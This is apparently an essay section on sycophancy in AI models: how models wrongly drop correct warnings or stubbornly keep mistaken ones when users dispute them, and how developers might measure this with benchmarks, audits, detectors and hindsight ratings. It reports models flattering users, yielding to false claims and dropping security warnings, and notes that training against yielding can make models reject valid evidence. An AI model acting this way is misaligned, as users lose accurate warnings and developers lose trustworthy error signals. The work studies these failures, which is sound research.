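Wrongful insistence can be as hard to notice as a delayed drug. Suppose an assistant wrongly insists that a man stop taking a safe cholesterol drug. He argues, gives in, and has a heart attack five years later. He is no more likely to blame the assistant than the man with kidney disease was. Users who weren't persuaded probably make most of the complaints about wrongful insistence, so d_I may be much lower among users who were persuaded.

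### Doctors who order extra tests

Doctors can be sued for missing an illness, and some order tests mainly to protect themselves. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005), in *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that attract many lawsuits. Of these, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% said they had ordered a scan that wasn't medically necessary. The doctors' insurance premiums were rising sharply, so they may have exaggerated.

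*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) has better evidence because it compares patients who could sue with patients who couldn't. Active-duty soldiers treated at US military hospitals had no right to sue for negligence, but family members treated at the same hospitals did. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that protection from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

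The effect seems real but modest. Few people complain about an unnecessary scan, because the patient is usually relieved by a clear result and an insurer often pays for it. But a patient whose doctor missed a cancer has suffered a serious loss, and has a medical record and a doctor who clearly had a duty to look for the cancer.

### What decides which error people see

These cases suggest that an error is more visible when four conditions hold:

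- The outcome arrives soon. Rain falls within hours of the forecast, whereas thyroid disease can develop over months.
- Everyone sees it. A storm soaks a whole town, but each doctor saw only a few of the children who had missed a lead test.
- Its cause is clear. Thalidomide caused a rare and striking injury, so doctors connected the cases. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and it stayed on the market for five years.
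- Someone had a recognised duty to warn. A patient can blame a doctor for a missed cancer. When the thyroid reminder failed, ordering the test was still the doctor's job, so nobody had much reason to suspect the software.

In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, a quick, public outcome makes an injury easier to name, a clear cause helps people decide whom to blame, and a recognised duty gives them someone to claim against.

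| Missing warning | Soon? | Seen by everyone? | Clear cause? | Recognised duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful drug | Sometimes | Once the press reports it | If the injury is unusual | Yes |
| Missed cancer | Often not | No | Often, once experts look | Yes |
| Thyroid test | No | No | No | Yes, but for the doctor |

An error can be punished without meeting all four conditions. A missed cancer may be discovered years later and only one family may know of it, but doctors still fear being sued. A strong duty can evidently make up for a slow and private outcome, because it gives the patient a reason to pay an expert to find the cause. These few cases can't show how much each condition contributes, and they differ in other ways, such as how serious the harm is.

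The conditions also apply to false alarms. The flood of alerts at Brigham was immediate, and doctors throughout the hospital could see that the software was wrong. The harm from needlessly delaying a useful drug appears slowly, and its effect on any one patient is unclear. This explains why false alarms draw the complaints in hospital software, while missing warnings draw them in drug approval.

### Coding, law, medicine and personal advice

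Users are most likely to catch a wrongly dropped warning in coding. Automated tests may fail within seconds, and the error message may point to the line that the programmer and the assistant argued about. Even then, some programmers will blame themselves, as students in Bo and colleagues' study often did.

But tests find only the faults somebody thought to test for. If the assistant drops a correct warning that hackers could read the customer database, the program seems to work until someone breaks in. Suppose 70 of every 100 wrongly dropped coding warnings concern faults that tests catch, and 30 concern security. If programmers report 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the assistant's developer receives about 14 reports, almost all about faults that tests catch. An assistant trained on those reports would learn to keep its warnings about such faults but could go on dropping warnings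 about security.

Legal advice varies just as much. The landlord's clause meets almost none of the conditions, because the trouble comes a year later, only he and the tenant are likely to know of it, and the law is unsettled on whether the assistant owed him anything. But in a court filing, a wrongly dropped warning about a weak argument may soon be discovered, because the other side's lawyers read the filing within weeks and gain from finding a mistake.

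In medicine, whether users notice a missing warning depends largely on how the harm appears. If an assistant withdraws a correct warning about a penicillin allergy and the user breaks out in hives an hour after taking the drug, the connection is obvious. But if a drug slowly damages kidneys that were already failing, the damage looks like the disease. Doctors have a recognised duty to warn, but a patient who follows an assistant's advice at home may never consult one.

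Personal advice meets the fewest conditions for noticing a dropped warning. Suppose an assistant warns a woman that an angry message will end a friendship, then drops the warning and agrees she should send it. The friend may stop speaking to her that evening, so the outcome is quick. But she can't know whether the friendship would have ended anyway, and she may decide the friend's reaction proves she was right to be angry.

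Because of these differences, a developer shouldn't assume that users will catch dropped warnings in one field because they catch them in another. A developer who hears mostly from programmers could get many complaints about wrongly dropped warnings and conclude that users notice the problem, while landlords and patients keep thanking the assistant for the same mistake.

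## Ways to find and count wrongly withdrawn warnings

If landlords and patients thank an assistant for dropping its warnings, its developer has to look for the ones it was wrong to drop. The easiest way is to ask the assistant questions whose correct answers are already known, dispute its replies, and see whether it changes them.

### Disputing answers that someone has already checked

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, did this with ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions about mathematics and medicine. Their mildest objection contradicted the model. Stronger ones added a claim of expertise, then a justification, and finally an invented citation. The researchers counted any change between right and wrong, in either direction, as sycophancy, and found it in 58.19% of cases. Answers went from wrong to right ("progressive" sycophancy) in 43.52% of cases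 and from right to wrong ("regressive") in 14.66%, so about three-quarters of the changes were improvements.

*FIGS* (2026), which introduces a newer test, criticizes SycEval for counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right under one label, so that accepting a valid correction raises a model's sycophancy rate. When Yang and colleagues used SycEval to study training stages, they counted only the changes from right to wrong. This measures wrongful capitulation better but leaves out wrongful insistence. SycEval's headline figures don't isolate wrongful insistence either, because the 42% of cases in which models kept their answers include both right and wrong answers.

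*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a large study of medical questions, has the same gap. Its pushback trials keep only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) is more complete. It reports the rates of change in each direction and also how often wrong answers stay wrong, which is close to wrongful insistence.

The gap matters once a developer uses the score as a target. Suppose users dispute 1,000 warnings, 400 of them mistaken, and the assistant insists wrongly 30 times and gives way wrongly 100 times. If the developer trains it never to back down, its score for wrongful capitulation becomes perfect, but it insists wrongly on all 400 mistaken warnings, so total errors rise from 130 to 400. The change could still be worthwhile if a wrongly withdrawn warning does, say, four times as much harm as a wrongly maintained one, because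 total harm would then fall slightly, from 430 units to 400. But the developer can't judge this with a test that counts only one kind of error.

Tests like these are cheap enough to run on every new version. Their main limit is that they cover only questions somebody has already answered. A language model also usually marks the replies, which can introduce errors. Fanous and colleagues checked their model's marks against just 20 human labels for each set of questions. Even if all 20 had matched, the model's true error rate could have been as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

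An assistant can also give a correct answer with so much encouragement that the warning loses its force. For example, it might keep stating the deposit rule while praising the landlord's reasons for ignoring it. According to FIGS, SycEval would pass such a reply. These tests also cannot measure d_C, because they have no real users to notice anything. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy research generally neglects how people perceive the behaviour, though participants in the experiment with novice programmers were asked about it.

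### Training against giving way can make a model stubborn

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, scored four small open models separately on yielding without evidence and on changing their answers for good reason. If a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the researchers gave the model a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion.

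| Model | Dropped a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models were less willing to accept evidence that came from the user. Qwen3 gave way far less than the others while accepting evidence only somewhat less often, so a model can be firm without ignoring corrections. But training a model to do this proved difficult.

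Ma and colleagues trained the models on pairs of replies in which the preferred one kept a right answer under pressure. The training made the models give way less in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less likely to accept the evidence in at least one of its two forms. The worst case was Llama 3.1 on a fact-checking set, where giving way fell by 32.9 points and acceptance of evidence fell by about 50. Some of the other losses were tiny. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 both firmer and more open to evidence. Training for both goals at once failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. The two behaviours depend on many of the same components inside the models, which may be why they are hard to separate.

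Real disputes are probably harder than this test, in which the user's bare objection always pointed to a wrong answer and the note always supported the right one. A model could do well by accepting anything that looked like a reference. In a real dispute, the user may give a bad reason, such as the landlord's "everyone uses it". In SycEval, objections with invented citations were the most likely to turn right answers wrong. A test of disputed warnings should therefore include bad reasons that sound convincing.

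Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in recent commercial models. They gave each model suggestions that conflicted with its own answers, and attributed them either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Half the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, because it adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, but it also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Even if every suggestion Opus 5 adopted from those sources was right, it rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

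Telling the models not to be sycophantic didn't solve this. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they reduced deference to both users and trustworthy sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. That is mildly reassuring about staged tests, where only a grader sees the answers.

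### What counts as a good reason to change

Suppose the landlord falsely tells the assistant that his Massachusetts flat is in another state, and the assistant drops its correct warning. This is wrongful capitulation, but the assistant had a good reason to concede, and a developer that punished it would teach it to disbelieve its users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore judge a change by the support the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be correct. Graders should probably record both the support and the correctness.

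Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to measure whether a reason was good enough. They ask a model how likely a claim X is, and how likely some evidence E would be if X were true or false. From those answers they work out what the model should believe after learning E:

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X)·P(X) / [P(E | X)·P(X) + P(E | not X)·(1 − P(X))]

The difference between this figure and the model's stated belief is its Bayesian error.

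For example, suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the clause is unlawful. It expects a landlord to reply "everyone uses it" 80% of the time if the clause is unlawful and 90% of the time if it is lawful, so that reply should lower its confidence only to 89%. If the landlord instead replies "the flat is in another state", which the assistant expects 2% of the time if the clause is unlawful and 60% of the time if it is lawful, its confidence should fall to 23%, and dropping the warning makes sense.

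The user's opinion may be evidence, since landlords sometimes know the law. BASIL therefore asks each question with no opinion, with a third person's opinion, and with the user's. If the model moves further for the user than for the third person, Atwell and colleagues count the extra movement as sycophancy. The average shift they found would move a 50% estimate from GPT-4o mini to 58% when a third person held the opinion and to 60% when the user did. Without the third-person comparison, the whole 10-point shift would have counted as sycophancy. The smallest Llama model's estimate would stay at about 49% for the third person but rise to 76% for the user.

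BASIL needs no recorded answers, so a developer could apply it to lease disputes without first hiring a lawyer. But it measures only whether an assistant's beliefs are consistent, so an assistant that starts out confidently wrong about Massachusetts law and adjusts its confidence perfectly from there has no Bayesian error. When models changed their beliefs too little, deference to the user usually moved them closer to the figure given by Bayes' rule. Almost any push in that direction would have helped, so a model that updates too little can get a better score by also being sycophantic.

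### Auditing a random sample

A developer can estimate how often each error occurs in real conversations by having experts judge an audit sample, a set of disputes picked at random whether or not anyone complained. In the earlier week of 1,000 disputes, 30 wrongful insistences drew 18 complaints, while 100 wrongful capitulations drew only 5. A random sample of 200 of those disputes should contain about 6 wrongful insistences and 20 wrongful capitulations, and multiplying these counts by five estimates the week's totals.

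A single sample will usually contain between 13 and 27 of the capitulations, which gives an estimate of 65 to 135, and between 2 and 10 of the insistences, which gives an estimate of 10 to 50. These ranges are wide but don't overlap, so the developer can still conclude that capitulations are more common, even though the complaints suggest the opposite.

If a lawyer charges $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes for each dispute, judging 200 of them costs $10,000. A large company can easily afford that once, but it would need separate samples for medicine and coding, and new ones after each major update. An audit of this size would also probably miss rare disasters. If one dispute in 10,000 ends with the assistant dropping a warning that would have saved a life, a sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including one.

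An automatic detector could pick out suspicious conversations. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise replies in which a model had reversed its view to suit the user. Given a sycophantic reply and an ordinary one, the best detector identified the sycophantic one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse on replies from models that weren't included in its training. These detectors were given only the reply. A developer's own detector could also use the original warning and the user's objection, which should make the task much easier.

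Experts would still have to check some of the conversations that the detector did not flag. Suppose it flags 200 of the 1,000 disputes, and these contain 60 of the 100 wrongly withdrawn warnings. Experts judge 100 of the flagged disputes and find 30 errors, then judge 100 of the other 800 and find 5. Scaling each count up to its whole group gives an estimate of 30 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 100. If the experts had checked only flagged disputes, they could not have known about the other 40 errors.

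### Correcting the complaint count

A developer could estimate the number of errors without paying experts by dividing the number of complaints by the reporting rate. If users report 5% of wrongful capitulations, 5 complaints give an estimate of 100 errors, but if they report only 2.5%, the estimate should be 200. Being off by 2.5 percentage points hardly matters for wrongful insistence, where 18 complaints give an estimate of 30 errors at a rate of 60% and 31 at 57.5%. The method is therefore less reliable for wrongful capitulations, even though their complaint counts need more correction. Chance also affects these estimates more, because 100 wrongful capitulations a week could produce 2 complaints one week and 9 the next, giving estimates of 40 and then 180 at a 5% reporting rate.

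The developer can't work out the reporting rate from complaints either. An audit could measure it, but users would have reported only about one of the 20 wrongful capitulations in a sample of 200, which is too few for a good estimate. A much bigger audit would fix that, but it would also count the errors directly. The developer could still use the rate to track errors between audits with little work, as long as nothing changed how easily users notice them, as an update that removed flattery might.

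The reporting rate also varies from case to case. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of sick people, whose likelihood of seeing a doctor depends on money and on how severe their symptoms are. Suppose four of the five complaints come from programmers, who report 20% of these errors, and one comes from a landlord, whose group reports 1%. Dividing complaints by reporting rates gives an estimate of 20 errors for programmers and 100 for landlords. Without the landlord's complaint, the total estimate falls from 120 to 20. If a group never complains, no correction can recover its errors, because any multiple of zero is zero.

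### When the decision hides the outcome

A developer that followed up every dispute would still learn only some of the outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains this difficulty using the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases him, so its records can't show what the jailed defendants would have done. The released defendants are a poor guide to the jailed ones, because the judge may have chosen between them partly for reasons that aren't in any record. The paper's solution uses differences between judges. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so the court can see how they behave.

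The lease case is similar. If the assistant drops its warning, the landlord uses the clause and may one day learn that it is void, but if the assistant keeps the warning and he removes the clause, nobody finds out whether it would have caused trouble. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for an evaluation come from the system it is meant to improve. Last year's outcomes depend on which warnings last year's assistant kept, so they can't show directly how a firmer assistant would perform.

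*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in some missing outcomes by assuming that experts who consistently decide the same way are probably right. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but it would fill in wrong outcomes for landlords, who nearly all accept the assistant's concession when they shouldn't.

Lawyers who audit a random sample avoid most of this problem because they can check a dropped warning against the statute without waiting for an outcome. Auditors can't check personal advice this way because, when an assistant drops its warning about an angry message, they can't look up whether the friendship would have survived.

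### Private conversations and experts who disagree

Someone auditing random disputes has to read conversations that users never chose to share. The landlord's conversation may name his tenant, who had no say, and the kidney patient's contains his medical history. Asking for permission brings back the selection problem, since people with embarrassing questions are probably the most likely to refuse. Removing names helps, but a rare illness in a small town may be enough to identify someone.

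A program could rewrite each dispute with invented people before an expert sees it, but the rewrite might lose the detail that decides the case, such as which state the flat is in. An automatic grader, like the one Anthropic used on its guidance conversations, needs no human readers, but it has to apply deposit law correctly.

Experts also make mistakes, and these matter more when the error they are looking for is uncommon. Suppose a lawyer misjudges 5% of cases in either direction. In the sample of 200, she finds 19 of the 20 wrongly withdrawn warnings but mistakenly adds 9 of the other 180 disputes. Her count of 28 implies a total of 140 instead of 100. If a second lawyer also judges every case and the developer counts only those that both consider wrongly withdrawn warnings, the estimate becomes about 92.

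That improvement depends on the two lawyers making different mistakes. If both learned the same outdated rule, a second opinion adds little. When the law is unclear, forcing a verdict would make the count look more certain than it is. The developer could instead report a range, from the number of cases that both lawyers call wrongful capitulation to the number that at least one does. It should be wary of training on the cases they disagree on, because an assistant rewarded for holding firm on those will learn to sound certain where the law is unclear.

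### Ratings given after the outcome

Users themselves would be better judges if they knew the outcome. *RLHS* tests this with simulated outcomes. In its main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer decides whether to buy one, and a language model then simulates the result, for instance that the new television doesn't have the 8K resolution the customer needed. The evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing this result. Because the result depends on the product and not on what the chatbot claimed about it, raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

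During training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator. When the evaluator gave its rating before the outcome, satisfaction rose over time, but the real value of the customers' choices fell. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. A choice was worth −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

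| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before people knew the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, although one was leading them to much worse purchases. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss harmful advice, but weaker evidence about withdrawn warnings, because the customers had no opinion to defend and never argued with the chatbot. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the version trained with hindsight 0.667, so training with hindsight helped only slightly there.

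Ratings given after the outcome also miss some mistakes. Only buyers learned whether the product met their needs, so if a chatbot wrongly convinced someone that no television was suitable, that person's second rating would not reflect the mistake. Similarly, a landlord who removes a lawful clause never finds out that he could have kept it. Later ratings could therefore reveal when a chatbot wrongly dropped a warning but miss when it wrongly insisted on one, at least if the user gave in.

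The lease case is also awkward because very few tenants in Furth-Matzkin's survey had taken or threatened legal action. A realistic simulation would usually end with the tenant leaving quietly and the landlord still satisfied, so the developer would also have to tell the evaluator what the law says. RLHS has a version of this, called oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator gets all the relevant information.

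But someone has to supply that information. If the simulating model wrongly reports that the clause is valid, the assistant will learn that dropping the warning was fine. The researchers correctly argue that mistakes in the simulation give the assistant no reason to mislead anyone, because its answers can't influence those mistakes, but it can still learn a false rule from them.

### Leaving the disagreement on record

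A note such as "I've drafted it as you asked, but I still think the deposit clause is unlawful in Massachusetts" may help users as well as the company's lawyers. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval, and the note would stop the landlord from taking the finished lease as approval.

Such notes would also make errors easier to count. A program could look for disputes in which the first reply contains a warning and the last one doesn't. If the assistant also had to give its reason for every concession, such as "You've told me the flat is in another state," experts could start with the concessions whose only stated reason was that the user disagreed. The developer would learn more from this than from hospital-style monitoring of how often warnings appear, because each case would include a reason that experts could check.

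Some users will find this wording annoying. When the warning is mistaken, the note still wrongly insists on it, though more mildly, and a landlord in another state might remove a lawful clause because of it. If the assistant attached such a note to every trivial disagreement, users would learn to skip them all, much as the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment became slow to respond to an alarm that was often false.

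Researchers could test whether the note protects users by randomly assigning disputes over correct warnings to one of three replies: the assistant argues again, proceeds with a note, or withdraws the warning. How many people end up with the unlawful clause would matter more than how they rate the conversation. If people who got the note kept the clause as often as people whose warning was withdrawn, the note would help count errors but not prevent them.

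### Telling users that the assistant may give way

A developer could instead warn people about the assistant. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third gave the same warning and added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

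The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The sycophancy warning lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations, how objective it seemed by 0.11, and people's willingness to use it again by 0.15. But it didn't reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right (a fall of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03) or more willing to repair the relationship. The longer warning did no better.

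The title's claim that labels don't change the chatbot's influence is a little too strong. The researchers decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. The results are compatible with both sycophancy warnings reducing people's belief that they were right by more than that. Of the four results, only the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship meets the researchers' standard for ruling out a meaningful benefit. Still, if labels do help, they don't seem to help much, and the effects on trust were also small.

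The researchers suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter users without believing they are being flattered themselves. They also suggest that a label may change people's opinion of the chatbot but not their feeling of being understood, which neither sycophancy warning reduced. Labels may work less well for a conflict with a friend than for a lease, because the landlord has less at stake personally. The experiment didn't measure whether people checked the advice or complained about it, so it can't show whether labels would raise d_C.

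More specific labels might work better. When the assistant concedes, the landlord becomes more confident in his clause because he assumes the assistant rarely gives way to users who are wrong. The label "May agree with you" doesn't correct that assumption, but a measured rate of how often the assistant does so would. The developer would first have to audit disputes between the assistant and its users. The landlord would still have to look up the deposit rules himself.
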